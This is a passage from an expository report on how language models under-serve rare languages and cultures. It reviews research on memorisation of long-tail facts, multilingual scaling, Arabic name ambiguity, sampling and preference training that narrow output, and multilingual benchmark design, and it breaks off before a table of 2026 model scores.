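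The same shares determine how much each group contributes to the model's updates. Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce the loss fastest. The total gradient is the sum of the groups' gradients, each multiplied by the group's share. Badhe and colleagues add that later updates from common material often overwrite those from rare facts. If each update used 1,000 randomly chosen passages of equal length, it would include one passage in the rare language on average, and 37% of updates would include none. Common optimisers partly compensate by enlarging updates to weights that seldom receive any, but this helps less with weights used for all languages.

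A language with a small share of the corpus need not have a high loss, because a model with enough capacity and training could fit the main language and then keep improving on the rare one. If the fit were perfect, each group's share of the output would equal its share of the corpus, an output ratio of 1. When capacity is limited, however, using more of it for one group leaves less for the others.

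In a simple model of that competition, each language has its own part of the network's capacity, c, and its avoidable loss is k/c, so doubling its capacity halves that loss. The total avoidable loss over the training text is lowest when each language's capacity is proportional to the square root of its share of the text. The main language has 900 times as much text as the rare one, so it gets 30 times as much capacity, and the rare language's avoidable loss is 30 times as high. Upsampling the rare language tenfold would roughly triple its capacity. Real networks do not divide their weights so neatly, and shared weights allow one language to help another.

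### Why rare facts need memorising

Grammatical patterns repeat across sentences, so a model trained on thousands of Swahili plurals can form the plural of a noun it has rarely encountered. Most facts follow no such pattern. A model cannot infer from other editors' biographies that John Tengo Jabavu started the newspaper *Imvo Zabantsundu*, so it has to store that fact separately. Badhe and colleagues note that a model can often reduce its loss on a rare fact by predicting a common continuation, such as a famous editor's name, instead of the correct one. This produces the fluent, plausible errors typical of answers about little-documented places.

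Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical account of why good learning requires storing single examples. The theory concerns classifiers, programs that learn to label things. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, much as "bird" covers many species. Feldman defines memorisation by comparing training with and without an example:

memorisation = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

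If a program labels a photograph correctly with probability 0.9 when the photograph was in its training data, and 0.1 when it was not, the memorisation score is 0.8.

A long-tailed dataset contains many subpopulations with just one example. Some of these examples are oddities that will hardly ever matter again. Others belong to rare groups that will still turn up regularly in use, around 1 time in n for a dataset of n examples. The program cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorise both to avoid failing on the useful ones.

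Feldman calculates how much error a program adds by not fitting rare examples, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the program fails to fit raises its expected error rate by at least 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. Ignoring them all would therefore add about 0.17 × 0.47, or eight percentage points of error (Feldman gives about seven).

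Anything that limits memorisation is therefore likely to harm rare groups most. Privacy-protecting training deliberately limits it so that a model cannot reveal one person's records. In an experiment that Feldman cites, such training lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Compressing a model to run on cheap hardware has a similar effect. Feldman uses the theory to explain earlier findings that both methods reduce accuracy disproportionately for less common subgroups. For poorer countries, the only affordable model may be a compressed one that has lost most of what it learned about them.

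The theory applies best to things a model can't learn from other examples, so it fits names and dates better than grammar. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by suggesting that a model can combine rare items it has memorised, so memorising an item may help with more than questions about that item alone.

### Counting documents and testing recall

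Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, then compared the counts with the accuracy of models whose training data was public. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten points for each tenfold increase in documents.

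People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested causation by training a smaller model twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but only a little on those that had few, which the original model had already answered badly. The experiment shows that the documents matter, but not how much each additional one helps, because it removed all of them at once.

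The document counts are approximate. In a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. The counts agreed closely between corpora, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that was rare in one corpus was usually rare in the others, so adding another general web corpus would do little to improve its coverage.

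These models are now several generations old. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in their introduction that a model would need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, but their detailed analysis put the number at over a quintillion. The thousandfold difference shows how uncertain such extrapolations are, and later work gives much lower figures.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the answers roughly followed

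quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.91 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.56 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is that size, scored 0.90 and 0.43.

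By the same formula, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600. Increasing model size is therefore very effective, but closing the last part of the gap would take an enormous model. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are over twenty times the size of the largest model they tested. The formula explains 60% of the variation in the results. All the questions were in English, so it cannot predict recall in Hausa or Quechua.

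Better training methods may not substitute for a larger model. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of a model's size. Among 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li predicted a rise of 1.29 points a month if the model size needed to store facts had shrunk at the rate reported for reasoning skills. The relation with size is partly built into the test, since Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed. That filter is less likely to explain the flat trend over time.

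The facts about a small culture would take up little of a model's capacity. Li cites estimates that a model can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a founding year takes about nine bits. With ideal training, a model with a billion parameters could therefore store over 200 million founding years. But this assumes that the training data repeats each fact often enough, which it seldom does for rare facts.

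### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

The newest models store more rare facts than their answers suggest. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the researchers gave each model the passage leading up to the answer and had it supply the missing words or answer a direct question about them. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in several phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

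The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where rare facts now get lost. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a measure of popularity.

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Both stored and recalled | 84% | 60% |

Most of the 24-point gap in the last row comes from recall. When the model worked through intermediate steps before answering, its recall improved by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones. Developers can therefore improve performance on some rare facts without adding text to the corpus.

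Wikipedia's least-viewed pages are still well documented compared with most local history. Even models with over a trillion parameters fail Li's harder questions, which include the research fields of scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Large models have stored nearly everything in a prominent encyclopedia but much less of what appears only in obscure sources. For a culture that Wikipedia barely covers, missing knowledge is probably still the larger problem.

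### When languages help each other and when they compete

Related languages share words and grammar, so training a model on text in one can improve its predictions in another, which researchers call transfer. But all the languages share the model's limited capacity, and adding more of them can reduce performance. This loss is known as the curse of multilinguality.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer, it compared a model trained on one language with a model trained equally on that language and another. If the single-language model reached a certain loss after 42 billion tokens, the bilingual model would need 84 billion to train on as much of that language. If it takes all 84 billion to reach the same loss, the transfer score is 0. If it takes only 63 billion, the score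 is +0.5, because training on the other language helped. If it takes 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

Researchers scored how much training on one language helped a model learn another, covering 1,444 pairings of 38 languages. They measured 80 pairings directly and estimated the rest. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison, and French for 16. Pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that did not. These negative averages mean that a typical partner took up more training than it saved. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language. The scores in the two directions were almost uncorrelated (−0.11), so help was not generally mutual.

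Colonial decisions about spelling still affect which languages benefit from a shared script. Missionaries and officials spelled Xhosa, Igbo and Hausa in Latin letters, so these languages can share tokens with English and French. Fulani in Adlam and Bambara in N'Ko, scripts that West Africans created for their own languages, share almost none. However, the advantage of a shared script is an average over many language pairs, and languages that share a script tend to be similar in other ways too. Comparing the same model trained on Hausa in Latin letters and in Arabic letters would test the effect of script more directly.

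For competition, Longpre and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of data:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The positive exponent, 0.11, means each added language takes up some of the model's capacity. Because training on other languages also helps, each language needs slightly less text of its own, which is why the other exponent is negative, at −0.04.

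To serve four times as many languages without losing quality, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total training data, which is 32% less data per language. Computing costs rise to about 3.8 times their previous level, almost in proportion to the number of languages. A developer can therefore avoid the loss of quality by paying for more computing, provided the text exists.

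The formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language, but many languages have too little. A 32% reduction in the text required does not help a language with only 10,000 tokens in total. Repeating the text helps only up to a point. Longpre and colleagues count the first pass through a text in full and each later pass for less, and their curves for Hindi and Swahili show diminishing returns after many repetitions.

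For a rare language, adapting an existing multilingual model is usually better than training one from scratch. In these experiments, a model trained from scratch on one language overtook an adapted multilingual model only after 144 to 283 billion tokens. The AfirkaLLM corpus has 18.6 billion tokens across all 256 of its languages.

### Arabic names and words with several meanings

Frequency in the training data also affects how well models handle a culture's names and things, but more text does not always help. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studied what the open model OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model more often produced items it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture was common in its training data, and it produced no such items for some rare cultures.

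Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found a more complicated relation in Arabic. They collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, in Arabic and English. They put the names into sentences that Arabic speakers had posted on the social network X and asked models to pick them out. The table gives the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

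| | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

The model did worst on Arab places and women's names in Arabic, even though one would expect its Arabic training text to cover them most. In English, the gap between Arab and Western items nearly disappeared.

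Naous and Xu then counted how often each name occurs in mC4, a public web corpus. As long-tail theory predicts, models did poorly on many names that occurred fewer than ten times. They did best on names that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. But accuracy fell for names that occurred over a million times, and much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

The reason is that many Arabic names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish *makloube* also means "flipped", so most of its occurrences may have nothing to do with food. A Western name such as "lasagna" usually has only one meaning when written in Arabic letters. The largest models found close to 90% of frequently mentioned Arab places with unambiguous names, but barely 70% of those whose names are also common words. Names can also be confused with words from other languages in the same script, as with the Moroccan town of Ouazzane,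 whose name looks like the Persian word for "weight".

Tokenisation makes this worse. Models did worst on Arab places whose names were a single token, especially when the token was also a common word. Such a token has the same starting representation whether it means a town or an adjective, so the model has to use context to tell them apart. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on these names than those with medium-sized ones. A developer who enlarges a vocabulary to lower the price of processing Arabic text, by splitting it into fewer tokens, could therefore make some Arab place names harder to recognise.

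These results show that a model can appear to favour Western culture for reasons that have little to do with how much Arabs have written. They do not rule out a data gap, since accuracy was also low for the rarest names. But it makes sense to check whether the names are ambiguous before blaming low accuracy on missing data.

### Whether scale and transfer will close the gap

Much of the recent evidence supports the optimistic view that larger models and transfer from the big languages will close the gap without special effort. Smith and colleagues' curve flattens at the top, so models stop improving on common topics while they catch up on rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many rare Wikipedia facts as popular ones. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, adding languages reduced performance less in larger models.

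For languages with a fair amount of text, such as Hindi and Swahili, the optimists are probably right that models are improving. A model can learn the grammar from the available text and draw on much of what it has learned in English about medicine or physics. But this progress has depended partly on developers, who chose the larger vocabularies and, by Longpre and colleagues' figures, have to pay for computing almost in proportion to the number of languages they serve. Because training minimizes average loss, they have little reason to spend more on a language with 0.1% of the text.

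There is much less evidence for languages with almost no text. Most of Longpre and colleagues' experiments used nine languages, the smallest of which was Swahili. Somide's translated sentences, Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts and Smith and colleagues' scholarly topics all require some written record. None of these studies shows that a larger model would become fluent in a language with only a few thousand tokens.

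Transfer also cannot supply knowledge that was never recorded in any language, however large the model. A model may be able to explain a Beninese law in Fon if an English book describes it, but it has nothing to transfer if the law exists only in the memory of Fon elders. A larger model might produce a more convincing guess, which would be harder for a reader from outside the community to recognise as a guess.

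## Measuring whether output is narrower than the data

Checking whether a model has widened a data gap requires a sample of its output. A corpus count or a test of recall isn't enough, because a model can store facts about a rare culture and still seldom produce them. In the 2025 Aeon essay *Holes in the web*, Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies responsible AI at Cornell University, calls this widening "mode amplification", after the mode, the most frequent value in a distribution. He imagines training data in which 60% of references to favourite foods are to pizza, 30% to pasta and 10% to biriyani. If someone asks a model for its favourite food a hundred times, he writes, pizza may come up more than 60 times and biriyani hardly at all.

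### The amplification test

Anyone can check such a claim for a model whose corpus is open to search:

1. Write a set of prompts, such as "For dinner last night we had", and fix the model's settings before looking at any answers.
2. Sample many answers to each prompt.
3. Find passages in the corpus that answer the same kind of request.
4. Mix the answers with the passages and ask people who know the cultures to sort them all by culture, with a category for texts that fit no culture in particular.
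5. Divide each culture's share of the answers by its share of the passages. The result is the output ratio.

Measuring the output share of a culture that is rare in the data requires a large sample. If a culture has 0.5% of the passages and the model reproduces that share exactly, a sample of 100 answers will still contain none from that culture 61% of the time. With 10,000 answers, the expected number is 50, and the measured ratio of output share to data share would usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 from chance alone.

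The result depends largely on the prompts. Nearly all answers to "Describe a Nigerian wedding" will be about Nigeria, however little Nigerian text the corpus contains, while "Describe a wedding" may produce none that are. Even small changes in wording matter. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that an image generator produced mostly men for a portrait photo of an attorney but mostly women for a photo of an attorney at work. An audit should therefore use several wordings that resemble what users type, and report the result for each.

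Counting words in the corpus instead of reading passages can make a model appear to amplify a bias when it doesn't. If a program counts every *makloube* in Arabic text as the dish, including those that mean "flipped", it overstates the dish's share of the corpus and understates its output ratio. Naous and Xu had models fill in a blank in sentences set in Arab culture, then compared the probability of each Arab name with the probabilities of 30 Western names. In Arabic, the preference for Western names was strongest when the Arab name was among those most frequent in the corpus, many of which are also ordinary words.

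### Temperature and cut-offs

A setting called temperature changes the model's probabilities before the software picks a token. It raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new p(i) = p(i)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(j)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so Dennison's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The table compares this with other settings for a model that has learned the corpus shares perfectly.

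| Setting | Pizza | Pasta | Biriyani | Output ratio for biriyani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Only the likeliest answers that together reach 90% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering the sampling temperature reduces a culture's share of the output more if that share is spread over many names. Suppose a model gives pizza a probability of 60% and forty local dishes 1% each. At a temperature of 0.5, pizza rises to 99%, and the forty dishes together fall from 40% to about 1%.

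The losses also multiply over a longer text. If a story needs three independent choices that each have a 10% chance, such as a Yoruba name, a Nigerian town and a local dish, it has a 0.1% chance at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its chance is about a hundredth of that. In practice, a Yoruba name makes a Nigerian town more likely, so the real loss would be smaller.

Raising the temperature often fails to broaden a model's output. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and explained why. A model typically gives most of the probability to a few tokens and spreads the rest over a long tail that mixes sensible and nonsensical tokens. A higher temperature raises the probability of the whole tail. Each nonsensical token remains unlikely, but there are so many that together they soon crowd out the rare sensible ones. Cutting off the tail removes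 both kinds. Larger models ranked sensible tokens only slightly better.

Narrow output does not necessarily favour the most common culture. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, when asked for a random city in the world, repeatedly answered Valparaíso in Chile, which is surely not the city web pages mention most.

Other parts of the software can have similar effects. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the templates that mark the user's and the assistant's turns in a chat make answers more alike, even at high temperatures. For image generators, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that the sampling method and its settings can change how biased the images are without retraining. An auditor should therefore run the test with the settings users get, and again at temperature 1 without cut-offs. The difference between the two results is the narrowing that comes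 from sampling.

### Preference training

When developers train a model on raters' preferences, a reward score stands for those preferences, and a penalty, whose strength is β, discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best solution to this trade-off is

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. If all three dishes earn the same reward, their shares stay the same. If raters give pizza one point more than the others and β is 1, pizza's 0.6 is multiplied by e, about 2.7, and the shares become 80%, 15% and 5%. Halving β to 0.5 makes them 92%, 6% and 2%. If the extra point goes to biriyani instead, with β at 1, its share rises from 10% to 23%. Preference training can therefore narrow or widen a distribution, depending on what raters reward.

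Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to favor typical answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. To test for this in training data, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, with the answers in each pair matched by prompt and correctness score. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer to which a base model (one that has had only pretraining) assigned a higher probability. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

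If the reward contains α times the logarithm of the original probability, the formula raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. The estimates of α depend on the rating scale and on how the study measured probability, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in any particular model.

### How much variety returns with a different prompt

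Zhang and colleagues tested when variety disappears by having successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model continue poems. They scored variety by how much the poems differed in meaning.

| Stage | Variety score with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After training on example answers | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

Each stage roughly halved the variety. Raters' preference for typical text can explain only the second drop, because the first happened before the model was trained on preferences.

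The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. With this kind of prompt, the preference-trained model kept 66.8% of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary prompt. Preference training had therefore made many answers rare without removing them.

Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state, eight models covered an average of 10% of the correct answers in 100 separate attempts. Asking for lists of 20 raised this to 64%, and adding probabilities raised it only to 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. With GPT-4o and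 a limit of 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the answers, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%.

Zhang and colleagues came close to an amplification test by comparing models' responses to questions with many correct answers against word counts from RedPajama, a public corpus. When asked for a US state 500 times, models repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. When models instead wrote down a probability for every state, those probabilities matched RedPajama's counts much better than their repeated answers did.

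But the training data for most of these models isn't public, so RedPajama is only a substitute. Its counts for "Washington" and "Georgia" also include mentions of the capital city, the president and the country. The comparison counts every mention of a state, although few of those mentions answer a request to name one. The repetition is real, but these figures do not give a reliable output ratio for any state.

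### Models that vary too much

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, question whether narrowing is inherent in language models. They measure narrowing by dividing the chance that two independent model answers to the same prompt match by the same chance in the human data. A ratio below 1 means the model varies more than people do. For the three dishes, two answers drawn from the data match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. At a temperature of 0.5, the model's answers match with probability 0.65, so the ratio is about 1.4.

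They tested four small models on answers to three social surveys, including the World Values Survey. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough further training on real survey answers, all four were close to 1. For programming problems, they scored how similar the solutions were. The ratios there started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models' solutions varied more than those of human programmers. Training moved these ratios towards 1 from both sides.

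Skobelev and colleagues also review mixed evidence on preference training. In one study, it reduced variety in summaries but did not meaningfully change the variety of responses to instructions. In another, model families differed in which training stage reduced variety the most.

Their ratio cannot replace counting how often each culture appears. If a model answered biriyani 60% of the time, pasta 30% and pizza 10%, two of its answers would match each other as often as two answers from the data, and the ratio would be 1 even though pizza had lost most of its share. A model could also be as varied overall as its corpus while replacing one rare culture with another.

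### Food and clothing in 110 cultures

Li and colleagues could trace OLMo-7B's output to its actual training data because the model and the data are both public. They gave the model prompts that identified a neighbour's culture and had it fill in what the neighbour was probably wearing or probably liked to eat. They sampled 300 answers per culture on each topic and extracted the dishes and garments.

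For each item, they searched the corpus for documents that were mainly about a culture and mentioned the item close to that culture's name. If one culture had a far higher share of such documents than the others, they classed the item as memorised for that culture. Items that the model produced for at least half of the cultures counted as generic.

| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Different items produced | 2,370 | 1,002 |
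| Items memorised for a culture | 46% | 26% |
| Answers with a memorised item | 4% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a generic item | 79% | 91% |
| Cultures with at least one memorised item | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |

The model could therefore produce many culture-specific items but usually produced chicken, rice, jeans or shirts. Memorised dishes made up 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. The model had memorised more dishes for cultures mentioned in more documents (a rank correlation of 0.67). Items from these cultures also appeared more often in answers about other cultures, as when the model described South Koreans wearing kimonos.

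These figures are solid evidence that cultures that are rare in the data get less specific descriptions, but some of the generic answers are correct. Most people in most countries probably are wearing a shirt, and the word "probably" in the prompt makes that answer more likely. The method also assigns biriyani to India and treats it as borrowed when the model mentions it for Pakistan, where it is just as much a local dish.

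The design cannot measure amplification between cultures, because every prompt named a culture and each culture received the same number of answers, whatever its share of the corpus. Preference training cannot explain the results, since OLMo-7B was a base model. The sampling settings discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which may explain part of the results.

### Rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

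People also lose regional expressions when they ask a model to improve their own writing. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, of which 601 were in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean, 89 in Nigerian and 539 in American. Five open models with seven or eight billion parameters rewrote each text under three instructions, producing 22,350 outputs. The researchers then searched the outputs for 108 regional expressions, such as "do the needful", which was once ordinary in British English and is still common in India.

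When the instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatical, the models removed just over half of the expressions:

| Type of expression | Example | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social standing | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" becomes "discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "revert back" becomes "respond" | 37.1% |
| All | | 53.1% |

The study's main figure is much lower, an average of 10.26% per text across all three instructions. The collection has only 624 regional expressions in 1,490 texts, so most texts have none. The definition excludes those texts, but the sample size in the statistical tests indicates that the average counts them as having lost nothing. The 53.1% figure is more relevant to someone whose email contains such an expression.

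An instruction to preserve cultural voice reduced the average loss by 29%, but some of this improvement was superficial. With one model, Mistral-7B, the share of cases in which a word such as "kindly" survived but lost its deferential tone rose from 8% to 23%.

The differences between models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B removed the least, but its output was the least similar in meaning to the original. That would happen if, for example, it had quoted the original among other text instead of rewriting it.

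Navneet and colleagues did not count how many American idioms the models removed from the American texts, so their results cannot show that models treat Indian or Nigerian expressions worse than American ones such as "touch base". The study compares the text given to a model with the text it returned, so it measures what the writer lost but not an output ratio.

### When apparent amplification comes from the comparison

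The strongest reason for caution comes from images. Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a public training set, and compared the share of women in training images and generated images for 62 occupations. They used four prompts and generated 500 images for each combination of prompt and occupation. Their measure of amplification was how much further from an even split the generated images were:

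amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

In their example, women made up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones. Those shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. But caption writers often mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions of female mechanics stated the gender 68% of the time, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender, and among engineers in the training images whose captions didn't mention it either, only 10% were women. The model's output therefore matched the relevant part of its data.

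Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions that don't state gender | 2.05 |

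Applying both restrictions removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The remainder was statistically significant for two of the four prompts. The 0.68 figure makes the model look less biased than it is, because many of those captions specified a gender, which the output matched 98% of the time. For prompts that leave gender open, 2.05 is a fairer estimate. The averages also exclude occupations that leaned towards women in the training data and men in the output, or the reverse, although some of those shifts could be large.

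Users who type "an engineer" still get 10% women, but the correction changes the explanation and therefore the fix. If the cause is how people write captions, rewriting the captions may help more than changing the sampling.

The same mismatch is likely with cultures, since writers tend to name a nationality when they expect readers to find it notable. Suppose a corpus describes 1,000 weddings, 100 of them Nigerian. Writers call 80 of the Nigerian weddings "Nigerian" but state a nationality for only 90 of the other 900. That leaves 830 descriptions without a stated nationality, of which 20, or 2.4%, are Nigerian. If 1.2% of a model's answers to "Describe a wedding" are Nigerian, the output ratio is 0.12 when compared with all the weddings and 0.5 when compared with only the unlabelled ones. The model has halved Nigeria's share, and the rest of the apparent shortfall arises because writers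 state the nationality of Nigerian weddings more often than that of others.

To compare a model's output fairly with its training data, an auditor can exclude passages that name a culture when the prompts don't, then choose the remaining passages most similar to the prompts. The closest match comes from giving the model the openings of real passages and comparing its continuations with the originals. The people sorting the texts by culture have to know Nigerian weddings, for example, well enough to recognise an unlabelled one from its names, clothes or food.

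### What the claim of mode amplification rests on

Dennison's essay presents mode amplification as a fact about language models, but its pizza figures are supposed, with no measurement cited. He attributes the effect to models learning to predict the most probable next token, but pretraining penalises the exaggeration he describes. On data with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that predicts exactly those shares has an average loss of 0.90. One that predicts 78%, 20% and 2% has a loss of 1.02, so training would push it back towards the true shares.

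Other parts of his account have better support. If the model has learned the right proportions, low temperatures and cut-offs must, by arithmetic, shrink a rare answer's share. Measurements show that chat models repeat a few answers to open questions, and that OLMo-7B produces fewer specific items for rarely mentioned cultures.

Models may give a rare culture a smaller share of their output than it has of their training data, but the evidence is still mainly by analogy from studies of poems, US states and the gender of engineers. None of these studies used matched prompts and passages to measure the effect for cultures. OLMo-7B and its corpus are open, so researchers could measure it there by removing the stated nationality from the prompts about a neighbour.

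## Testing how well models serve a language's speakers

A model can mention a culture as often as its training data does and still serve that culture's people badly. To find out whether someone who asks a question in Hausa gets as much help as someone who asks it in English, a tester has to set comparable tasks in both languages and report a separate score for each.

### What to test, and in what order

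1. Understanding: can the model follow a request in the language and reply in it?
2. Factual accuracy: are its answers to questions of fact right?
3. Reasoning: can it solve a problem that takes several steps?
4. Speech: does the software turn what people say into the right text?
5. Safety of advice: does it avoid dangerous answers, for instance about medicines?
6. Cost: how much does a correct answer cost, and how long does it take?

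The order matters because an early failure can look like a later one. A model that misreads a Yoruba word problem will get the answer wrong even if it can do the arithmetic. Giving the model the same problem in English shows whether the reading or the arithmetic went wrong.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* gives results for AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. These are some of the scores for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

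| Task | English | African average | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| Exam questions | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| School maths | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |

This model could probably have sorted bank customers' requests in these languages, but it would have been a much worse maths tutor in them than in English.

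The English score needs checking too. In the same set of results, Llama 4 got 11.2% on the exam questions in English and 15.8% in African languages. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Most likely, the scoring software failed to find the answers in the model's replies. Anyone who looked only at the gap between the two scores would conclude that the model worked better in African languages.

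### Translated tests and tests by native speakers

Most multilingual tests are translations from English. Because every language gets the same questions, a difference in scores should reflect the language rather than the difficulty of the questions. But the content is foreign to many speakers of the languages tested. Global-MMLU, for example, is a 42-language version of a set of exam questions written largely for Americans. Shivalika Singh and colleagues, who released it in 2024, found that 28% of the questions they examined required culturally specific knowledge. Of those that required knowledge of geography, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

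Bad translation can make a question unanswerable, which lowers the score of even a model that knows the language well. Global-MMLU uses professional translations for some languages and machine translation for others, so part of the gap in scores between languages may come from the quality of the translations.

Native speakers can write test questions about things that people ask in their own language. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) brings together 22 datasets in 64 African languages. Some are translations, while others start from local material, such as tweets. However, questions written separately for each language may differ in difficulty. MILU, a test based on Indian examinations, has different questions in each language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% on it in Hindi and 91.7% in English, according to the system card from its developer, Anthropic, but these scores don't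 show that the model's Hindi is better than its English.

A translated test is better for measuring how far a model's performance in a language falls behind its performance in English, while a test written by native speakers is better for deciding whether the model is good enough for a particular use. Neither replaces a test of what the model knows about the speakers' culture.

### Scores for models released in 2026

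Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives its current models' Global-MMLU scores in 14 languages other than English, each as a percentage of the model's English score.

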